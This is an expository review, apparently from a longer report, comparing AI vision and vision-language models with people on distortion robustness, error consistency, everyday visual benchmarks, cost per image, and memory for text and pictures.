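| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws everything in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
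| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares much lighter or darker | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with scraps of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the overall figure for the best person combines the top scorers on each. People's leads on Mosaic and Glitched are too small to mean much, because a score from 300 pictures has a margin of error of about five points. But people beat every model on the strongest version of Vertical lines. The models' leads of 35 points on the checkerboard and 41 points on the geometric shapes are far too big to be luck.

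The Stickers result needs more careful interpretation because the scraps cover about 92% of the object at the strongest level, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models were using bits of visible background. For example, a patch of water between the stickers suggests a boat. This kind of shortcut failed at new camera traps. People also guess from the surroundings when they can't see an object well, but the models made better use of what was still visible.

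Li and colleagues found evidence that the distortions were new to the models. They compared features of the pictures and found that LAION-C was considerably further from the web collection than ImageNet-C was. Models that did about equally well on ImageNet-C also got widely different scores on LAION-C, which suggests that LAION-C tests something else. Glitched is probably the least novel of the six distortions, since the researchers based it on a public program for making such effects, but the models outperformed people even without it.

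A further experiment showed how much information the distorted pictures still contained. The researchers trained one large model on separate photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on Mosaic rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, and on Stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%. Both scores are well above the best person's, so neither people nor ordinary models were close to the limit. (People might also improve with thousands of practice pictures, but nobody tried.)

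LAION-C is strong evidence that classifiers can recognise images that don't closely resemble their training data, but it tests only one sort of novelty. The photographs under the distortions came from ImageNet, and many of the models had trained on other photographs from that collection. A chair under a layer of stars is a new kind of picture, but the chair and the room are still typical of what people like to photograph. ObjectNet and the camera traps tested the opposite case, using clear pictures of things in unexpected poses or places.

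### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers with the same score may have misclassified different photographs. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers make mistakes on the same items more often than would be expected by chance.

Suppose Ines and a classifier each label 100 photographs and each get 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree (both right or both wrong) on 68%. Now suppose they agree on 76%.

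| | Expected by chance | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Only Ines right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the classifier right | 16 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement | 68 | 76 |

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

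Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the two observers failed on exactly the same photographs, 0 means their mistakes were unrelated, and a negative value means each tended to succeed where the other failed.

The counts from the original ImageNet comparison give an error consistency of about 0.30 between the well-practised person and GoogLeNet, and about 0.23 between the two people on the 204 photographs that both of them labelled. These values don't establish that the person was at least as similar to the network as to another person, because observers who are right nearly all the time make too few mistakes to compare. The two people were both wrong on only five photographs, and two of those had incorrect official labels.

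Researchers therefore use harder pictures. On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average error consistency of 0.33 between people and only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. The networks' errors were much more alike. ResNet-50 scored 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network whose designers had added loops to imitate the brain's visual system. CORnet-S was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was, and slightly further from them than AlexNet, a network from 2012. These pictures exaggerate the difference between people and networks because their makers designed them to separate shape from texture. The gap was smaller on silhouettes, where the more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes.

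In 2021 tests, models trained on larger datasets made mistakes more like people's on some of the 17 image sets, but not all. On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45, and much lower for many models, so models that outperformed people still tended to get different pictures wrong.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the human answers from 2021 with those of 31 models. Earlier studies often averaged results over all strengths of a distortion, including some at which people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy and left out those that reduced it to chance. They also checked whether two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, for example whether both called a blurred cat a dog.

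People agreed with each other more than with almost any model. The most human-like models had learned from captioned pictures. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like mistakes when the pictures were mildly distorted, but their mistakes under heavy distortion had almost nothing in common with people's. Vision transformers, by contrast, made their least human-like mistakes under mild distortion. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to matching how much people agree with each other.

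That conclusion holds for their models, which were mostly several years old, but a few newer ones have since reached the human level on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, showed 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including recent general-purpose ones, and compared the models' answers with those of ten people. The average person named 72% correctly, and the average error consistency between two people was 0.49. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, and four of these also had an error consistency of 0.49 or more with the group. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency, at 0.59.

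Newer versions did not always make errors more like people's. Claude Opus 4.7 named more silhouettes correctly than Opus 4.6 (81% against 78%), but its error consistency was only 0.33. These figures are rough because they come from 80 pictures, but across all 45 models, accuracy poorly predicted whether a model failed on the same pictures as people.

### Does equal accuracy mean equal recognition?

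One answer is that only accuracy matters. Someone using an app to identify a plant cares whether the answer is right, not whether the app confuses the same plants as a botanist would. People also make different errors from each other. Error consistency between pairs of Athreya and Malladi's ten observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, and we would still say that the least typical observer could recognise objects.

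Treating human mistakes as a goal is also odd. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must fall towards 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If Ines is right on 80% of the photographs and a classifier is right on all of them, they agree on 80%. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so their error consistency is 0. A low value can therefore mean that a model makes different mistakes from people or that it makes very few mistakes.

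Two people labelled the same 204 ImageNet photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, whereas GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. A person and a machine that make mistakes on different photographs can likewise correct each other's errors, provided somebody can tell which of them is right.

The other answer is that different mistakes are a warning of failures elsewhere. Many rules can produce the same score on one set of photographs, and the mistakes help show which rule a system has learned. Suppose Ines and a classifier both recognize Otto in 95% of photographs from the park. Ines fails when he is facing away. The classifier has learned to detect his red collar, so it fails when his fur hides the collar. If Tom buys him a blue collar, Ines's accuracy will stay about the same and the classifier's will fall sharply. Someone could anticipate that drop by looking at the photographs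 the classifier got wrong, but not from its score alone.

Early ImageNet networks and people were both right about 96% of the time on clear photographs with 16 categories to choose from. On harder pictures, the networks' mistakes had little in common with people's, and the networks did badly when the texture, pose or background changed. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that models whose mistakes differ from people's may depend on brittle features, which stop working when conditions change. They did not test whether such models later fail more often. The LAION-C results count against a simple version of the argument, because the best models beat people on distortions that were probably new to the models, even though their mistakes were rather different from people's.

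Error consistency also can't prove that two systems work alike. Both might fail on the same photographs because those photographs are dark. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

Equal accuracy on one collection of photographs is therefore weak evidence that a system recognizes objects as well as people do, and a difference in their mistakes is a good reason to test the system under other conditions. If it then matches people's accuracy across new poses, places, textures and distortions, the remaining difference in mistakes matters much less. No single experiment here tests the same models and the same people on all of those changes. In nearly all of the experiments, people and models also only name everyday categories, which leaves out other parts of perception, such as counting objects or judging which of two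 is closer.

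## General-purpose models tested against people and specialised vision systems

Vision-language models can do more than name things, so researchers can compare them with people on a wider range of everyday visual tasks, and with specialised systems on the tasks those systems were built for. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models had overtaken specialised systems at several tasks, such as finding objects in crowded photographs. They were still far behind specialised systems at restoring damaged pictures and reading microscope images, and they missed things that most people can see within a minute.

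### Finding, outlining and measuring

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 34 visual abilities. Where possible, they compared the scores with those of a specialised model or with published human scores.

Segmentation means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object. Grounding means finding the thing that a phrase such as "the dog beside the paint" describes.

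Researchers score a box that a model draws in object detection by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the correct box around Otto is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the model draws a box of the same size two units too far to the right. The boxes share 80 square units and cover 120 in total, so the score is 0.67. Rasheed and colleagues accepted any score of 0.5 or higher, so this box passes. A box four units too far to the right scores 60/140, or 0.43, and fails.

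Higher scores are better in this table, except in the last two rows, which give errors.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Segmentation | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Locating people's joints | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Finding described objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Identifying structures in microscope images | 23.8 | 57.1 |
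| Restoring damaged photographs (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Estimating depth | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in three dimensions | 1.40 | 0.61 |

The lead in detection is large, but only GPT-6 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max beat the specialised detector. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not, scoring 31.1. The lead in segmentation is less certain, because the same paper later reports that extra reasoning did not close a gap with specialised models.

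Some of the reference scores are also easy to beat. All six models beat the reference score for finding a described object in a three-dimensional scene, but that score came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general-purpose model. People scored 95.0 on this task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8.

Specialised models did best where an answer has to be exact. The 13-decibel difference in restoration means that GPT-6 Astra's pictures had roughly 20 times as much squared error. In one test, it worked with an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but four pins had become five and the writing on a banner had changed. Such changes may be acceptable in holiday photographs but not in medical scans.

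GPT-6 Astra produced some of its results by writing and running programs, which makes it hard to tell how much the model itself saw. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running the models' programs on a system that did not contain the test image. The models could look at the image, zoom in, and lay their own drawing over it, but their programs had to draw the answer from scratch, for example the outline of every gland in a microscope image. Every correct line therefore had to come from what the model had seen.

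Ten models attempted 54 tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 points out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each. No other model reached 40. All ten were better at getting the rough content right than at placing it precisely. The top three earned 72–85% of the credit for rough content and 60–67% of the credit for exact pixels. They also did worse on real images than on computer-generated ones (40.8 against 73.8 for Gemini 4 Argon), though the two kinds of image were used for different tasks.

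Tang and colleagues also ran specialised programs that could read the pixels directly. A network for tracing blood vessels in the retina scored 97.5, while the best general-purpose model scored 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the difference in vision, since drawing dozens of fine vessels by typing coordinates would be awkward even for someone who saw them perfectly. Other leads were small. For example, a program that measures motion between video frames scored 60.3 against 57.4. The specialised programs' scores come from only one image per task.

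Specialised programs were much less useful outside their own tasks. Even when the researchers chose the best available program for each of the 54 tasks, the average score was only 24.6. Only seven of the 34 task-specific methods matched their task exactly, so many of the programs were stand-ins. Someone could no doubt train better ones for most of the tasks, but would have to collect the data first, whereas the general-purpose models needed only instructions.

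### Time and cost per image

A specialised model is usually much faster. A plain classifier runs its network once per image, while a language model runs its network about once for every token it writes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per simple question and Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852. Companies count these tokens differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But even 204 tokens means about 200 runs of a network that is usually far larger than a classifier.

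Hard images cost much more. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave visual puzzles to three coding agents, which are general-purpose models set up to write and run programs. The agents took 12.5 to 14.7 minutes per image and cost $2.74 to $7.63, while people took 34 seconds. At the shortest time and lowest cost, 10,000 images would take a single agent 87 days and cost $27,400. These puzzles were unusually hard for the models, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of asking whether a photograph contains a dog.

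Extra reasoning also raised the cost by up to 13 times in Rasheed and colleagues' tests, sometimes for a small improvement, while tools raised the cost by only 4–20%. None of these researchers timed specialised models on the same images, so their results don't give an exact speed ratio.

Speed matters far more for a camera that checks thousands of parts an hour than for Ines, who has one question about one dog. The two kinds of system can also work together, as when a general-purpose model calls a segmentation program to pick out individual objects before counting them.

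### Following lines, counting and hidden figures

Several groups have built tests from tasks that people find easy. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

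Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-puzzle version to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points lower than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so their exact scores may not hold elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues called their puzzles ActiveVision because solving them takes repeated looks at the picture. In one puzzle, the solver follows a rope lying in loops from one end and lists the labelled points along the way. A program generated each layout, so the researchers knew the right answer, and an image generator then made it look like a photograph. Claude Fable 5, which led many tests of reasoning and programming at the time, solved three of the 85 puzzles without tools.

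In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid words, animals and faces in pictures. One picture seems to show cats, but its light and dark areas also spell a phrase. A model that describes only the cats gets no credit. The models recognised about 78% of animals in ordinary photographs, so they could usually name an animal when it wasn't hidden.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about everyday images. One image shows a speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four leading models, with three tries each, all answered "grito", the Spanish word for "shout", which fits the bubble's jagged shape. Another question is how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries.

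| Test | Questions | Best model | Its score | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyVision, January 2026 (Chen and colleagues) | 388 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% (16 adults) |
| ActiveVision, July 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 85 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% without tools | 96.1% (3 people) |
| GestaltBench, November 2026 (Pu and colleagues) | 2,813 | GLM-5V-Turbo | 29.7% | 66.4% (7 people, 120 of the questions) |
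| HumanSightBench, November 2026 (Su and colleagues) | 2,876 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% with three tries | No overall score; three annotators solved every question |

Only the last of these tests included a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so the first three gaps describe older models. GestaltBench appeared in November, but its newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At least one of the weaknesses behind those three gaps has since shrunk. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%, although there were only about 25 such questions.

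In four of the 12 kinds of picture in GestaltBench, at least one model scored above the human average. The best model recognised 88% of animals drawn in sparse black and white patches, while people recognised 71%. For mirrored writing, the figures were 79% and 37%. People did far better on phrases hidden in scenes, with 89% against 18%.

### Why the scores disagree

GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7% on counting in Rasheed and colleagues' tests and 27.5% in Su and colleagues' tests, even though it was allowed three tries in the second. Since the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the questions and the scoring.

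Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, which can by itself create a large gap between human and model scores. Suppose a person and a model each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions the model got wrong, the model scores 0% and the person still scores about 95%. Su and colleagues also required three annotators to solve every question, which raises the human score. Their test is good evidence that models fail many questions people can answer, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

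Selection of this kind doesn't explain the result on ActiveVision, because a program generated the puzzles. The researchers did choose types of puzzle that are hard to describe in words, so a low score shows a real weakness but is little evidence about vision as a whole.

Strict marking could also explain the models' low scores. ActiveVision gives no credit for a partly correct list, so a model that followed each step of a six-step path correctly 90% of the time would complete only 53% of the paths. But the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a path in the three puzzles that required an ordered list, so more lenient marking would not have raised their scores much. In GestaltBench, most models had to describe a picture without being asked a precise question, which may have lowered their scores. But when Pu and colleagues gave three models the same 60 questions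 as two of their human participants, the models scored only 18–30%, compared with 67% for the people.

Tools made a larger difference. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the ActiveVision puzzles when it could write programs, up from 3.5% without them. Programs helped most with comparing shapes, which a computer can do by measuring them. They helped much less with following paths, where the agent based on GPT-5.5 solved one puzzle out of 25. In a hedge maze, one agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. The agent then accepted a route through the hedge, although it could see the marked picture.

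The human samples are small, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one on ActiveVision, where the three people scored 94%, 96% and 98%. Small samples are a bigger problem for defining ordinary ability. BabyVision's 16 adults all had university degrees, and ActiveVision's three participants are too few to show how much the rest of the population varies. People also make many mistakes on GestaltBench, where they scored 66%.

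### Do models put pictures into words too early?

Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn a picture into words and then reason about the words. People can follow a line by eye, but a model that relies on a description such as "curves down to the left" can easily switch lines at a crossing, because the description may fit several lines in a tangle.

Vision-language models convert a picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers, rather than literally replacing it with a description. The tokens stay in the context window, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, attention can return to them at any step of the reasoning. A model could therefore in principle re-examine a crossing, but it may not do so effectively, or the tokens may lack the necessary detail.

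Some results fit Chen and colleagues' explanation. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased its cost on ActiveVision almost a hundredfold, but its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. More words cannot restore a detail that the model has already lost. However, the results would be the same if the detail never reached the image tokens, in which case words would not be the cause.

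The "cirto" mistake may have another cause. The models may have detected the letters well enough but given too much weight to the word they predicted. People make similar errors, as Palmer's experiment with the loaf and the mailbox showed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models do better when they can draw their answers instead of putting them into words. They had three image generators mark the solution on the picture. The best got 18.3% of 280 puzzles right, and none solved a single maze. This is only modest evidence against the idea that words are the main obstacle, because the generators were different models and may have been worse at understanding the puzzles.

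Results from newer models show that answering in text does not permanently limit what a model can see, although putting pictures into words may have hurt older models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both answer in words, but GPT-6 Astra solved three times as many of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench. In MarrBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 76 out of 100 on edges and strokes by writing programs full of coordinates, so text can describe positions quite precisely.

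Better training has narrowed some gaps more slowly than others. The HumanSightBench counting score rose only from 10.7% to 27.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The scores don't show which changes to the models caused the improvement.

### What a scene implies

People sometimes need memories of someone to notice that a scene is odd, but they can also infer a lot from a scene without knowing anyone in it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a clip stops running after a bus. The researchers rejected questions that a clear close-up would answer, because they wanted to test inference rather than eyesight.

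Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, managed 53.6%. Reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed, which helps the human score. But Guo and colleagues don't mention removing questions because models could answer them, so the comparison is fairer to the models than HumanSightBench is. The models were also improving quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 30.0%.

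Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it could rarely guess the answer from the question alone. With them, it did worst on social questions, such as what someone intends or who is in charge, scoring 46.1% compared with 89.1% for people.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model misjudged something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In another 41%, it failed to infer something out of view or missed the clue that pointed to it. Faulty logic caused only 5%. When models misunderstand a scene, then, they have usually got the facts about it wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a customer for a shop assistant will misunderstand the conversation however well it reasons.

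Closer inspection corrected some of these errors. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% in a single attempt and 51.3% in a harness that let it inspect the pictures step by step. OpenAI's models gained only 5–8 percentage points from a similar harness, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. Across the models tested this way, missed clues fell from 154 to 110. Enlarging a flat picture does not add information about distance, and mistakes about depth, such as taking two things that overlap in the picture to be side by side, hardly changed (102 before and 101 after).

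### Easy questions that models sometimes fail

A model that usually interprets images correctly can still be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues tested reliability with 544 simple questions, more than half about pictures. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four, and those within a group differed only in details, such as the names or the layout. The researchers chose questions that at least one older model had got wrong, and kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

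GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest and best model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated that if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times, it would get all 16 answers right 92.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind on single tries but scored 63.0% on this stricter measure.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes were mostly on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

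Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the remaining groups. The best model was therefore more accurate than the average person, even though the researchers had selected questions that people could solve. All four people were right on 63% of these questions. No person was asked the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

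People and models also tended to fail at different things. People did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard. On the final set, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Because the two sets of questions were not identical, only the order of the categories can be compared. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one.

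Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on all six of its recorded tries, and the other half came from questions that it got right only some of the time. The second kind is harder for a developer to find, because a model that fails a question once in 20 tries will probably get it right in a single test.

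## Experiments on memory in AI systems

In most tests of vision, the model can see the picture while answering the question, whereas Ines had to rely on what she remembered from the park. Experiments that remove the picture, or place it within a long history, measure two different abilities. The first is holding information, as when a system reads that Otto is Tom's terrier and can say so later. The second is learning from it, as when a system that has seen twenty terriers gets better at telling apart terriers it has never seen. A file of notes may be enough for holding information, because it only has to return what was written in it, but learning has to change how the system handles new cases.

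### Holding text

General-purpose models easily beat people at memory tests that psychologists have used for decades. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tests to 50 people and nine models. The tests included repeating a list of digits, spotting repeated words, retelling a short story and answering questions about a memorised map. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat lists of up to twenty. The models scored close to perfect on all ten tests, and asking them to imitate people with limited memories mostly made little difference.

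The stories and maps disappeared from people's screens before they saw the questions, but stayed in the models' context windows, so the models could still refer to them when answering. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer from four short notes instead, the models' scores on most tests became more like people's.

Models can fail to recognize a sequence even when it is still in their input. Berman and Deng showed models a stream of 512 random symbols and asked whether a short sequence, such as "4 1 8", had appeared in it. Only three of the openly available models they tested got at least 60% right, when guessing would get about 50%.

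In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past 30 days. They showed each person pairs of 50-word passages and asked which came first in the book. Two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 judged the same pairs with the whole novel in their context windows.

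People and models both scored near chance when the passages were close together and improved as the distance grew. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. The larger model did better than people at one range of distances, 16,000 to 24,000 words.

The models did not need the plot to judge the order of passages. They did about as well when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The researchers traced the ability to a single attention head, which retrieves a signal for how far into the text a passage appeared. It is unknown whether people use a similar signal or work out the order from the story, since hardly anyone would read a shuffled novel. The readers and models showed a matching pattern, but the readers had to remember the book for up to a month, while the models still had the text in their input.

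### Pictures in long conversations

*MemLens* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for pictures with 789 questions about long, simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. The questions require a system to find a fact, combine facts from three to eight conversations, put events in order, keep track of a fact that changes, or decline to answer when the evidence is missing. Usually, part of the answer appears only in a picture. For example, the text might mention "the bridge in this photo", and only the photo shows that it is the Golden Gate Bridge.

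To check that the pictures mattered, the researchers asked two models the 634 questions that depended on them, giving the models only the relevant facts, with and without the images. GPT-5.4 got 93.1% right with the images and 1.7% without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89.4% with them and 1.9% without. Many earlier tests lacked such a check, and models could answer most of their questions from the text alone.

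The models did much worse when they had to find the evidence in the full conversation. The table compares three models that read everything against two systems that keep an external memory and read only a selection from it.

| System | Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Reads everything | 58.7% | 55.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reads everything | 54.1% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
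| GPT-5.4 | Reads everything | 52.7% | 52.3% | 49.6% |
| Mem0 | External memory | 31.8% | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| MemAgent-7B | External memory | 32.8% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

Combining facts from several conversations was the hardest task. GPT-5.4 answered every such question correctly when given only the relevant facts and images, but 28.2% correctly when given the shortest full conversations. When Ren and colleagues supplied only the conversations that a question needed, accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%. The models could therefore do the reasoning, but they often failed to find all the relevant facts.

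These results make external memory look worse than it is. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Delivered*, point out that all seven memory systems ran on small models with at most eight billion weights, and that four of them received captions instead of pictures. Jiang and colleagues gave a model of similar size ten messages from the stored conversation, with the original pictures. At 32,000 tokens, the model scored 51.3% with those messages and 50.8% with the whole conversation. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 7.7 percentage points higher with the ten messages.

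For one model, keeping the pictures improved accuracy more than perfecting the search for relevant messages. In one conversation, a user sends a photograph of salmon and later asks where the smaller piece lies compared with the main fillet. The model correctly answered "to the right" when it had the photograph, but "on top" when it had only the message's text. Across 173 questions, removing the pictures from the right messages cut accuracy from 43.9% to 30.1%. Replacing the messages that the search had found with exactly the right ones raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. The same replacement raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points with two larger models, so finding the right messages matters more once a model can make good use of them.

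### What captions lose

A caption such as "a grey terrier in a park" can't distinguish one grey terrier from another. *MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that store images with systems that store detailed captions, using 371 questions that varied in how much detail they needed. Captions did about as well as images on questions about the general scene. On questions about a particular person or object, the best image-based system got 65.5% right and the best caption-based system 44.6%. On questions about the finest details, such as colour, texture or small print, the scores were 63.9% and 38.9%.

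Stored images caused a different problem when things changed. Suppose Tom sends a photograph of Otto in a red collar in March and one of him in a blue collar in June, then asks in July which collar Otto is wearing these days. A search for Otto's collar matches both photographs equally well, because nothing in the March one shows that it is out of date. In MemEye, image search often found pictures on the right topic but missed the latest one. Written records tracked such changes better. When given only the latest valid picture, the model did nearly as well as it did with the whole history of relevant pictures, so the main difficulty was choosing the right one.

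The best system answered only 49% of the open-ended questions correctly. The tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model, and the 371 questions are spread over twelve combinations of detail and difficulty, so the score for any one combination is rough. The general lesson that a system should keep both the original picture and a dated written record is still convincing, because it fits what Jiang and colleagues found with different models and questions.

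Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a system of roughly this kind in *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* and tested it on something close to the case of Otto. They invented ten users, each with friends, pets, possessions and about 172 events, and generated pictures in which a given dog or mug looks the same each time. Some of the 696 multiple-choice questions are about a person, pet or object that has appeared before. Others require inferring, for example, that a user with a cat bowl in the kitchen probably owns a cat.

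Their system, VisualMem, handles a new picture in three steps:

1. It reads the picture together with the conversation around it, to work out who is in it and whose home or belongings it shows.
2. If this is unclear, it sets the picture aside as pending, and looks at it again when a later picture or remark identifies the person or place.
3. Once the picture is clear, it stores a reference image of each person, pet or object, along with written facts about them.

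All the systems in the comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the full history of about 325,000 tokens in its context window, the model got 95.1% right. The best earlier memory system got 56.0%. VisualMem got 84.1% while giving the model only about 2,000 tokens, and 91.1% on questions about pets and belongings. In a version of the system that saw less of the surrounding conversation, removing the pending step cut accuracy on people from 95% to 60%. VisualMem also rejected 95.7% of 438 lookalikes, such as someone else's similar dog, and accepted 1.1%.

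This is the best evidence that external memory could let a machine recognise Otto and connect him with Tom. But the pictures were generated to be consistent, and real photographs of a dog vary more. Stored files don't fade, so the passing of time is not much of a test for a machine. The number of similar entries in the store matters more, and 172 events is far fewer than Ines would have experienced in eight months.

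Storing pictures in the weights has worked much less well. *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory* (2022) tested networks on pictures from experiments by Brady and colleagues and by Konkle and colleagues. The networks needed about ten exposures to reach the recognition accuracy that people reach after one. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) trained models to link each picture with a code, then asked about the picture using only its code. The models also did poorly on this test.

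### Efficiency, compression and calibration

Two systems can give the same number of right answers and still differ in how good their memories are. ECCBench, the test that Berman and Deng's streams of symbols come from, measures three further properties.

A system is more efficient if it needs fewer calculations to reach the same accuracy. For example, if two systems both answer correctly that "4 1 8" appeared in a stream, but one needs 40 billion calculations and the other 4 billion, the second is ten times as efficient.

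Compression is how much more accurately a system remembers input that follows a pattern than input that is random. The stream 1 2 3 1 2 3 1 2 3 should be easier to remember than nine random digits, because a short rule can replace the list. If a system gets 85% right on predictable streams and 53% on random ones, its compression is 32 percentage points. Berman and Deng distinguish compression from guessing which parts of the input the questions will cover. A system that stored only the faces in a long video would do well on questions about faces but badly on questions about cars. Berman and Deng's questions cover every part of the stream equally, so such guesses don't help.

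Calibration is whether a system answers only when its memory is reliable enough for what is at stake. Suppose a system is 60% sure, a correct answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and declining earns nothing. Answering earns 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 points on average, so the system should answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering loses 1.0 point on average, so it should decline. In general, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ times what a right one earns, answering pays only when the system's confidence exceeds

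$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 25% under the first scheme and 80% under the second.

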